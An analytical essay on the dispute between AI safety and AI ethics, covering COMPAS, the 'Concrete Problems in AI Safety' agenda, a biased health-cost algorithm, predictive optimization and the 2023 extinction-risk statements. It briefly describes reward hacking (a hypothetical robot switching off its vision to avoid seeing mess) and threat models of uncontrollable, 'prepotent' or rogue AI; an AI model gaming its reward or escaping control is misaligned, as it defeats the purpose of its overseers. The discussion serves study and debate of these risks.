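The dispute over COMPAS was mostly about whether its errors were distributed fairly, which is a narrower question than whether a court should use a score at all. A large technical literature on measuring and correcting unfairness followed. Some of the shift from asking whether to delegate decisions to asking how well machines make them therefore happened within AI ethics, and it would be odd to blame that on people worried about superintelligence.

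### What Crawford claimed

In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford called the worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She thought that the loudest people in that debate were affluent white men, who might have little else to fear from AI, and that people who already faced discrimination had more immediate reasons to worry, including COMPAS, predictive policing and job advertisements.

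In October she and the law professor Ryan Calo argued in a *Nature* commentary, *There is a blind spot in AI research*, that fear of future AI was distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in hospitals and courtrooms. They said nobody had an agreed method for assessing what such systems do to people over time. They considered the usual responses inadequate: complying with the law, building values into a design, and debating thought experiments such as whom a driverless car should hit. They wanted researchers to study how a system affects all parties at every stage from design to use.

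The examples are good evidence that AI was already hurting people, but not that worry about superintelligence caused the neglect. Neither piece measured what researchers would otherwise have worked on. The complaint about the missing method is perhaps more interesting, because it would hold even if nobody had ever written about superintelligence.

### *Concrete Problems* and what it set aside

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the most influential technical agenda in the field, came out in the same month as Crawford's article. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, also wanted to move the discussion away from superintelligence. They agreed with critics that extreme scenarios can lead to imprecise speculation, and they thought researchers could study accidents well using the machine learning of the day.

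By an accident they meant a case where a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". They illustrated five sources of accidents with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision.
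- **Scalable oversight.** Nobody has time to inspect every room, so the robot learns from cheap signals, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor.
- **Unsafe exploration.** The robot experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** The robot takes habits it learned in an office into a factory, where they are dangerous.

They also argued that wrong objectives have general causes and do not simply show that a designer was incompetent. One cause is Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions stops doing so once a system optimises it hard. An office that uses more bleach may well be cleaner, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

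Near the end of their paper, Amodei and colleagues listed six related topics they would not cover: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. They said this work had "both urgency and great promise" and expected it to intersect with their own. But the list omits whether to automate a decision and how someone might appeal against one, and their definition of an accident excludes harm that a designer knowingly accepts. Robodebt's averaging would hardly count as an accident under that definition, since officials got the calculation they had ordered.

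Earlier in the paper, Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems which only recommend something to a human user "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", a claim that has held up less well. Their example was speech systems, which they contrasted with machines that run industrial processes. But COMPAS also only makes recommendations, and a judge who follows one can keep someone in jail.

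### A health program that predicted the wrong thing

The case for overlap is strongest in a study of American healthcare. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial program that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. Wang and colleagues identify it as ImpactPro, made by Optum. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted how much each patient would cost.

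Cost seems a sensible proxy, since sicker people generally need more treatment. But the American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, partly because they had worse access to care. Suppose, hypothetically, that it spends $2,000 a year per chronic illness on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients, and that the program selects anyone whom it expects to cost at least $8,000. A white patient then qualifies with four illnesses, while a Black patient needs five. More formally, if cost is *k* × *n*, where *n* is the number of illnesses and *k* is the spending on each, a cut-off of *t* selects patients with

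*n* ≥ *t* / *k*,

and the lower a group's *k*, the sicker its members have to be. Better prediction wouldn't help, because a program that predicted cost perfectly would apply the unequal thresholds perfectly. Leaving race out of the data wouldn't help either, and the real program did leave it out.

Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the program selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a correction, replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5 per cent.

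The second figure shows the size of the disparity, but it is higher than a hospital could expect from new software, because the simulation used illnesses that the researchers could count afterwards, whereas a hospital has to predict them. When the researchers trained their own models, predicting active chronic illnesses instead of cost still nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent.

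By any ordinary standard this is racial discrimination, since equally sick people got different treatment and race explains the difference. It is also a misspecified objective, because the program did well at a task nobody really cared about. The closest match in *Concrete Problems* is scalable oversight, where designers fall back on an easily measured signal because the true objective is hard to measure. It is not a pure case of Goodhart's law, since cost was already a misleading measure of Black patients' needs before any software optimised it. Even so, someone who had spent years thinking about badly chosen objectives would have known to ask what the program was predicting.

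Overlap between problems does not mean that one field helps the other, though. Obermeyer and colleagues, who were health researchers and an economist, found the fault by comparing scores with medical records and did not need a theory of misaligned AI. The case is also unusually favourable to the overlap argument because hardly anyone objects to the hospital's aim of giving extra care to the sickest patients, and a better target brought the program closer to that aim. With COMPAS, people disagree about whether the aim is acceptable.

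### Testing the list on systems in use

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) applied the safety vocabulary to real failures. They took three of the five problems and found deployed systems that seemed to fit each. Both had worked at the AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded. They posted the paper in 2024, but its newest references date from 2020.

They chose two fatal crashes as examples of unsafe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify a pedestrian who was not on a crossing. The operator had been looking at a phone. Safety researchers call a similar problem absent supervision. Uber had a safeguard against it, because managers could review how operators behaved, but they rarely did. American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

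In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. Its driver could have overridden the system at any time, which is roughly what safety researchers mean by safe interruptibility. He didn't, and investigators named overreliance on automation among the causes.

Raji and Dobbe illustrated side effects with Netflix, which had released customers' viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations and then faced a privacy lawsuit. They argued that the term "side effect" suggests a surprise, but a company may know that it is trading other people's interests for a better product. They doubted that Netflix would have backed down without a law protecting video records.

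Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson was trained on guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The centre never used Watson on actual patients. Raji and Dobbe contrast this with IBM's work on genomics, where the data were structured and consistent, and suggest that only some tasks suit machine learning. They reached this answer to the question of whether to delegate by examining a problem on the safety list.

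They conclude that safety researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice as well as in theory, test their categories against real cases, and give the people a system affects some say in what counts as safe. Dobbe (2025) was still making a similar complaint five years later in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, his response to an international expert report on AI safety.

The four cases show that a safeguard can work as designed and still save nobody, because an institution neglects it or a person doesn't understand when to use it. *Concrete Problems* contains little about such failures. But four hand-picked cases can't show how often the safety vocabulary misses the main cause. The technical faults were also real, since better software would have detected the pedestrian and the truck.

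### Attempts at reconciliation

By 2018, people were writing papers about the dispute itself. In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He argued that the more important division was between people who build AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists both belong to the second group, so each gains when the other persuades engineers or politicians to care about consequences. He added that it would often be wiser to emphasise near-term AI, since more people were interested in it. If he was right, attention to one set of harms increases attention to the other, contrary to the distraction argument. However, he proposed this as a strategy and had not measured the effect.

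In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh also called the division a mistake and wanted researchers to study the connections. The rules and habits people adopt for today's systems may shape what they can do about later ones.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, did the most careful work on the labels. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for four separate things:

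| Dimension | What researchers choose between |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current systems, or much more advanced ones |
| Impacts | Effects now, or effects far in the future |
| Certainty | Problems that people understand fairly well, or speculative ones |
| Extremity | Harm at any scale, or mainly very large harm |

Each is a matter of degree, and they don't always go together. COMPAS is a current system, but if courts relied on such tools for decades, the resulting inequality might be very hard to reverse. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two-camp picture had led people to neglect the lasting effects of ordinary AI, and they placed their own research in that area.

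Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the labels lead to bad arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the real disagreement was over how important and feasible it is to work on the problem now.

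This clears up a good deal, but two researchers could agree on all four dimensions and still ask different questions. Both might study current systems, immediate effects, well-understood problems and harm at every scale, while one measures the error rate of a bail program and the other asks whether a court should have one. The most interesting form of the distraction argument is about this difference, which none of the four dimensions captures.

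The proposals to reconcile the two fields also came largely from the AI safety side. Baum ran an institute on global catastrophic risk, ÓhÉigeartaigh directed a centre for existential risk in Cambridge, and Prunkl worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. People in AI safety evidently wanted the connection, and some were even reassured by their critics' work. In 2019 the safety researcher Rohin Shah cited the burst of research on fairness as a sign that people notice when AI fails and do something about it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote his remark to disagree with its optimism.

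### Delegation becomes the central concept

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, went further than the other bridging papers and built a whole research agenda on delegation. They examine how each of 29 directions for technical research might reduce the risk of human extinction. They treat every relationship between people and AI as people delegating a task to AI. They say they chose this framing partly because it keeps people "responsible and accountable" for the systems they use.

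They argue that successful delegation requires people to understand what a system will do (comprehension), tell it what they want (instruction), and stop or repair it when comprehension and instruction fail (control). They then classify delegation by the number of people or institutions delegating and the number of systems they delegate to: one to one, one to many, many to one, or many to many.

They thought that most earlier safety research had focused on one person using one system, and that this arrangement would not last. If someone builds a powerful system, others will want a share in controlling it, its owners may disagree about how to use it, and competitors will copy it. They argued that researchers should therefore prepare for many people delegating to many systems before the need arises.

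Critch and Krueger also set out how safety, ethics and existential safety relate:

- AI systems in use in 2020 posed no existential risk, because they were too limited.
- Those systems did pose safety problems, and some solutions might carry over to stronger systems. A solution that worked only on weak systems could be dangerous, since it would make people feel safe.
- Fairness, accountability and transparency are mostly not safety problems now, but they could become existential ones. If a few systems came to have enormous influence, unethical control over them could threaten everyone, much as badly governed institutions can endanger the public today.

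Critch and Krueger do ask whether to delegate, at least to what they call prepotent AI, which nobody could stop and which would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has. They think building it looks like an unnecessary risk from many perspectives, and ask why people wouldn't instead build very useful AI that isn't prepotent. They also worry that people who hand over most of their work may grow weaker, physically and mentally. Reviewing automated decisions one at a time would not reveal this decline.

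In the preface, Critch and Krueger say that in 2020 they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. This counts against the distraction argument, because it is hard to argue that extinction had taken over the technical agenda by then if researchers who wanted to study the risk could not find it discussed there at length. One explanation Critch and Krueger give is that most of the relevant work also bears on smaller problems, so researchers prefer to explain it through those. A critic could answer that extinction was still the unspoken motive, and for some researchers it surely was.

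The framework's weakness in cases such as benefits or bail is that it focuses on the people who delegate. Robodebt was a simple case of one institution delegating to one system. Its officials understood the averaging, gave the instruction and could have switched the system off, so they had comprehension, instruction and control. Dana, who received the false debt, had delegated nothing. Critch and Krueger do want oversight by politically and ethnically diverse people, but their reason is that others will insist on a share in any system powerful enough to affect them, and people on benefits are seldom able to insist.

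### Where the overlap runs out

Wang and colleagues studied predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS fits this definition, but Robodebt does not because it applied a fixed rule and predicted nothing. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and chose eight consequential ones, including a tool that scores job applicants, one that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment, COMPAS and ImpactPro. They checked each of the eight for seven flaws.

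Setting those flaws beside *Concrete Problems* gives a fair idea of how far the two fields overlap.

| Flaw | Example | Counterpart in *Concrete Problems* |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail, set because someone seems likely to reoffend, can make reoffending likelier | Partial: feedback loops |
| The target differs from what matters | Arrests in place of crimes | Wrong objectives and cheap proxies |
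| Training data differ from the place of use | In some places that used one bail tool, violent reoffending was over ten times rarer than in its training data | Distributional shift |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model with two facts about a defendant nearly matched COMPAS, which could use 137 | None |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | The false alarms of COMPAS | Set aside as fairness |
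| Proper appeals would eat up the savings | Defendants could not correct wrong criminal records that COMPAS used | None |
| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | A proposed score for kidney transplants would have rewarded patients for losing kidney function young | Goodhart's law, though there the machine does the gaming |

Three of the seven match well. The first flaw in the table concerns an assumption behind the usual defence of these tools. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that many policy problems need only a prediction, as when someone decides whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, so a good forecast is enough. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real decision about people that works this way. A student may look likely to drop out because she is failing or because her family is moving to another city, and tutoring helps only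 in the first case. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) proposed designing and evaluating such systems as interventions instead of treating prediction as an isolated task.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every tool. Much of the evidence is only partial, including all seven entries for a program that scores life insurance applicants. They attribute some of this to companies that publish little, but it still makes their finding weaker than it sounds.

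They therefore conclude that developers should have to show why a tool is not harmful, whereas campaigners now have to show that it is, and they supply 27 questions to help with this. They also suggest what an institution could do without such a tool. A college could acknowledge how poorly anyone predicts success and draw lots among applicants who meet a minimum standard. An agency could return to published categories. A court could help defendants turn up for their hearings instead of punishing them for a forecast that they won't. These practical answers to Weizenbaum's old question are the part of the paper furthest from *Concrete Problems*.

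Wang and colleagues mainly argue that predictive optimization fails by its own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. In the 2023 draft they called it "presumptively illegitimate" for that reason. They toned down the abstract for the version published in 2024, where the concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms". This argument doesn't rule out a tool that meets those standards. They mention only briefly that such tools may also lack authority, because they move decisions from public representatives to technical staff and companies. An agency that buys one may unknowingly let the developer make policy.

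The overlap ends at that brief point. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. In their example, the scheme goes wrong in all the expected ways. But even if the predictions were accurate, equally so for every group, and hard to game, the state would still be refusing a licence to a careful sixteen-year-old because people who resemble her have crashed. She could not have known the rule in advance, and no legislator would have voted for the combination of facts that counted against her. Making the system more accurate or more obedient would not address either complaint.

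The best reply is that software has no authority of its own, but a legislature can give it some, as a constitution does for a judge. The legislature could approve the risk score, publish how it works, and give applicants a hearing before someone who can overrule it. One could add that the present rule refuses licences to careful fifteen-year-olds because of their age, and that officials who use their own judgment can be inconsistent and prejudiced. Wang and colleagues accept part of this, since they grant that a flawed system may be legitimate when every alternative is worse. If this reply is right, people already know how to give authority to a system that works but lacks it. Critch and Krueger give safety researchers their own reason to help, because the question of who may direct a system gets more dangerous as the system gets stronger.

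This reply does show that the two fields are relevant to each other on questions of authority. It doesn't show that progress on alignment brings progress on authority, and alignment may sometimes make problems of authority worse. Before Robodebt, compliance officers read each file and could have objected to a debt based on an average. Software that does what the department wants removes that obstacle, and the more reliably it does so, the less the department needs anyone else's agreement.

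## The public dispute over extinction risk, 2021 to 2025

Until about 2020, people argued over AI safety and AI ethics mainly in journals and on specialist forums. Then the argument moved into open letters and newspapers. Crawford had written about bail programs and job advertisements, but the later participants were mostly concerned with large language models, systems such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word.

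### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's research team on ethical AI. With the linguist Emily Bender and her student Angelina McMillan-Major, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which appeared in March 2021. Bender (2022) recalls that they had noticed language models getting larger and asked what the risks might be. They argued that training such models uses a great deal of energy, that there is too much training text for anyone to check properly, and that the models absorb the prejudices in it. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability, without understanding them, and warned that readers would mistake its fluent text for the work of a mind.

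The paper makes its own distraction argument. It raises the concern that the rush to build bigger models was drawing researchers away from cheaper and possibly better ways of getting computers to understand language. This argument does not involve superintelligence.

Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and in December 2020 the company announced that it had accepted her resignation. She says that Google fired her. The company complained that the paper ignored relevant research. It fired Mitchell in February 2021. One of the industry's best-known groups working on present harms had lost both its leaders in a dispute that began with a paper criticising a technology Google was investing in. There is no sign that worry about extinction played any part. But when technology executives later won praise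 for warning about AI, Gebru and Mitchell had reason to notice that the industry welcomed those warnings more than their own.

### The pause letter and its first footnote

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The first work in the letter's list of references is "Stochastic Parrots".

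The letter asked whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilization. Its signatories insisted that unelected technology leaders should not decide these questions for everyone. Like Bostrom, they were asking whether humanity as a whole should delegate decisions to machines. They wanted new regulators, audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm. They did not mention software that decides on benefits or bail, or any right to appeal its decisions.

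Gebru and her three "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she had founded after leaving Google. In DAIR (2023), they supported some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and that the letter addressed none of the harm already happening. They listed worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

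The critics were right about workers and data, but their criticism was unfair on synthetic media and concentrated power. The letter's first question is about propaganda, and its signatories clearly objected to a few executives deciding for everyone.

They had a better point about responsibility. Talk of "powerful digital minds" makes it sound as though the machine acts, whereas "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". This is close to Nissenbaum's warning about blaming the computer. They also wanted the people affected, such as migrants facing automated border controls, to have a say in the debate, and so came close to asking how people can contest a system.

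Both sides rejected the belief that automation is inevitable, which had led Matthias, Wallach and Allen to stop asking whether to delegate. The critics described the race to build larger models as a set of choices that companies made for profit. The signatories must have believed something similar, or they would have had no reason to ask for a pause. The two sides disagreed about which choices mattered. Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

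### Twenty-two words on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

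The statement was deliberately short because, as the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Fortune (2023), a longer one could obscure the main message. A short preamble on the center's website acknowledged that AI posed many urgent risks but said people found it hard to speak up about the worst ones. The press release also called it crucial to deal with harm that people were already suffering. Newspapers quoted the sentence people signed, which included none of this. Fortune asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben whether signing might take attention away from climate change. He said that, having watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, he hoped people might deal with one of these challenges in time.

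Critics were already objecting. After Hinton left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), who study the ethics and law of technology at Oxford, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems. In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors thought talk of doomsday encouraged countries to race for AI, which brought companies investment and weakened calls for regulation. They also thought it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

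Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. In their last paragraph, they asked policymakers to rely on research into AI's harms, including "the harms caused by delegating authority to automated systems". They had in mind poor people losing power and heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families.

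Only one sentence of their article addresses this old question about delegation. Most of the article is about chatbots: unreliable text, stolen training data, traumatised data workers, and company research that outsiders can't reproduce. Other critics still discussed decision systems. That June, for example, researchers wrote in The Conversation about AI-based decisions in areas including the labour market. But if benefits software and bail scores lost attention in 2023, some of it probably went to ChatGPT, including among critics of extinction talk.

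### Why the critics expected a loss

Extinction warnings could do harm even if everyone who gives them is sincere. *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, by the bioethicist Nancy Jecker with Atuire and other colleagues, argues that a contrast effect makes a biased algorithm look trifling next to the end of humanity, so people stop worrying about it. Researchers in Zurich later tested this psychological claim.

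The other mechanism is scarcity, which the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors described in 2023 in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. Governments pass a limited number of laws a year, academics can't study every risk, and people tend to pay attention to what others are paying attention to. Making extinction a global priority therefore pushes something else down the list. This can happen without anyone caring less about wrongful debts.

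Ranking problems by urgency is especially harmful here because the top problem stays at the top for so long. When an ordinary emergency ends, people can turn to other problems, but the danger that defenders of AI safety describe lasts as long as people build more capable AI. Someone like Dana, who is disputing a debt she doesn't owe, may therefore hear every year that her problem is real but not the most pressing one.

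Richards and colleagues also claimed that giving priority to existential risk may make it harder to deal with known harms, but that "the converse is not true". They thought a rogue AI could threaten humanity only if people first gave it automated factories or weapons, so ordinary work on today's systems would also prevent catastrophe. Their examples of conflict between the two priorities are more useful than the general claim. Limits on publishing AI models might keep dangerous ones out of circulation, but could also stop outsiders from examining them. A researcher who must fill in forms about extinction may spend less time checking whether her system repeats social biases.

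If attention is finite, though, an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on loss of control, so finite attention alone is no reason to favor work on present harms. Richards and colleagues also need to assume that work on present harms helps with future ones much more than work on future harms helps with present ones. That might be true of rules about automated weapons, but it is much less obviously true of appeals against a benefit decision. They also conceded that some research on existential risk should continue, and that talk of superintelligence might at least interest politicians in AI safety.

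### Who gains from the warnings

Gebru called extinction talk a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. The charge is more plausible as a claim about incentives than as a claim about a plot. A company that warns its next product might threaten humanity is also telling investors that the product will be very powerful. It can volunteer for rules about systems that don't exist yet, which require little of it for now, while a rule against wage theft by management software would cost its customers money immediately. Hanna and Bender pointed to what they considered toothless voluntary commitments, made by AI companies at the White House in the summer of 2023.

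Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, AI researchers who had helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures, replied in TIME with *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). They pointed out that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries in trouble, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the danger of their products.

The academics' support for the statement is good evidence against the view that it was a marketing ploy, but a company can profit from a warning that other people give sincerely. The comparison with tobacco is weaker, because a tobacco company that admits the danger is admitting that the cigarettes it already sells kill people, while an AI company that warns of extinction is mostly talking about something it hasn't sold yet.

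Companies can also profit from the opposite message. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* had four authors, one of whom was a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta, too, stood to gain if regulators didn't treat powerful models as dangerous in themselves. Commercial interests exist on both sides, so they don't show which side is right.

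### The cost of being wrong

The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied to *Nature* in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Price had been academic director of two Cambridge centres concerned with AI and existential risk, and Connelly was running one of them at the time. They thought it absurd to think that people can't worry about two things at once. Their more serious complaint was that the editors had dismissed a danger without considering the consequences of being wrong.

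Hospitals give heart tests to many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one person with a heart attack is so much worse. In general, Price and Connelly argued, the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Let *q* be the probability that the danger is real, *X* the loss if it is real and nobody prepares, and *c* the cost of preparing for nothing. If preparation works, the bail program's rule applies again, and preparing is worthwhile when

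*q* > *c* / (*c* + *X*).

If *X* is eight billion deaths and preparing needlessly is as bad as 8,000 deaths, then a one-in-a-million chance of *X* is enough to justify preparing. Price and Connelly themselves suggested commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude standard. This standard is hard to apply because they don't say what corresponds to a flight.

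Critics can accept this reasoning and still ask who bears *c*. In the bail case, the defendant who would have done nothing wrong bears it by going to jail for everyone else's safety. If attention to extinction delays the reform of welfare software, people on benefits bear it. Price and Connelly's remark about worrying about two things at once amounts to claiming that *c* is close to zero. So the two sides disagree about the size of *c* as well as the chance of disaster, and *c* is easier to measure.

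Richards and colleagues compared the defenders' reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of hell is supposed to outweigh everything else. The comparison is fair to someone who relies on a one-in-a-million chance, but not to people like Hinton, who thought AI might surpass human abilities within 5 to 20 years and that the danger was considerable.

Price and Connelly also cited the *Challenger* space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. Their lesson was that good institutions listen to their own experts, especially when they find those experts annoying. That is a fair lesson for *Nature*, and it applies at least as well to Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell.

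### Common causes, different remedies

Brauner and Chan argued that the two concerns are compatible and that the harms have common causes. One cause is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. Their example was the hospital program that used cost as a proxy for need. Another is competition and cost-cutting combined with weak accountability. For this they cited the Dutch tax authority, which used risk profiles to accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty by demanding repayments they did not owe.

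They proposed four remedies:

- democratic control over the supply of computing power and data, for instance by having governments monitor who uses large amounts of computing power and why;
- independent audits of AI laboratories, with standards that systems must meet before and after release;
- meaningful human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI at all in very dangerous roles such as lethal autonomous weapons;
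- more spending on safety, transparency and social effects, with much more public money for groups outside industry.

Brauner and Chan made the best short case for cooperation from the defenders' side. They noted that people who depend on welfare systems have had little say in the automation of those systems, and admitted that work on present harm sometimes differs from work on extinction.

But their remedies would not have helped equally in the cases they cite. Monitoring large computing projects would not have detected the Dutch risk profiles, let alone Robodebt, which divided annual incomes by 26. Audits of AI laboratories would have missed the Dutch tax authority too. Human oversight might have helped if the official in charge had the time and authority to disagree with the software. Common causes therefore give the two fields a reason to cooperate, but not every remedy for one set of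 harms would work for the other.

### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind AGI

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the dispute from the effects of talking about extinction to the origins of the ambition to build AGI. They had coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs common in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four welcome, roughly, using technology to improve human beings, the spread of new kinds of minds into space, or the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Rationalism here refers to the community that grew up around Yudkowsky. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with reason and evidence, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

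In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and say that the movement to build AGI has kept many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while companies use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. On this account, AI safety both distracts from the harm and helps the people who cause it.

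An argument about misaligned AI could be sound whatever its origins. Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on eugenics. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task because they know what it is supposed to do and where. A system meant to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can establish that it is safe. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks. Their advice brings back the question of whether to delegate decisions to machines. It also resembles Yampolskiy's demand for proof of safety, although he and Gebru agree on little else.

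Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, replied in the magazine *Asterisk* with *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan granted that the acronym helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share even when they disagree. For example, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths, but both expect AI to shape the whole future. But Brennan objected that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in colonising space. Brennan also thought that large donors in the movement divide their money between present and future people, and that the real disagreement with Torres was factual, because whether people worry about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years.

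Brennan is right about this when the probability is high. A 1 per cent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million of the people now alive, and nobody needs a theory about future generations to take that seriously. At one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 living people, fewer than die from many ordinary problems. Counting a hypothetical trillion future people raises it to about a million. At such low probabilities, whether extinction risk ranks above those problems depends on how much weight future people are given. Brennan partly concedes this by saying that a longtermist should consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes over a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction from climate change, while others should only give the climate somewhat more priority.

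### Swoboda and colleagues on the four effects

By 2025 the distraction argument had appeared in dozens of interviews and opinion pieces but seldom in a philosophy journal. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument as claiming that talk of existential risk has four effects, and judged each as follows.

| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract from present harm? |
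|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT explains it more simply | Not shown, since money could go to both kinds of work |
| Executives dominate the policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly: they are prominent, but academics and others also speak | Unlikely: executives have long dominated such debates through money and power | It could, but industries lobby this way anyway |
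| Companies frame the debate around the future | Little evidence: Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from its Gemini model unacceptable | Unlikely: whistleblowers accused OpenAI of stopping staff from reporting risks at all | Somewhat, if companies talk abstractly about the future and play down current harm |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent laws suggest not: California's governor signed bills on deepfakes | No: he vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk | Possible in principle |

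They also rejected the premise that such effects must distract from present harm, because attention is not always fixed and concern about extinction may lead people to think about other risks too. They did grant that there are some trade-offs, and gave the example of the data a model learns from. Someone worried about bias may want to spend heavily on cleaning that data, while someone worried about extinction may think cleaning it does nothing to reduce the danger that matters most.

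Their verdicts are reasonable on investment but much less well supported elsewhere. One apology by Google is weak evidence of how companies usually frame the debate, and OpenAI could have silenced its staff while also talking about the future in public. The governor's veto shows that one politician resisted a bill about catastrophic risk, but also that California's legislature had spent time passing it, and Richards and colleagues thought legislative time was scarce. Swoboda and colleagues do cite the article by Richards and colleagues, but for its argument that people will have chances to stop a dangerous AI.

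Their reconstruction also makes the argument easier to defeat than necessary, because it requires all four effects when one that leads to a real loss would be enough. It leaves out the contrast effect that Jecker and colleagues describe.

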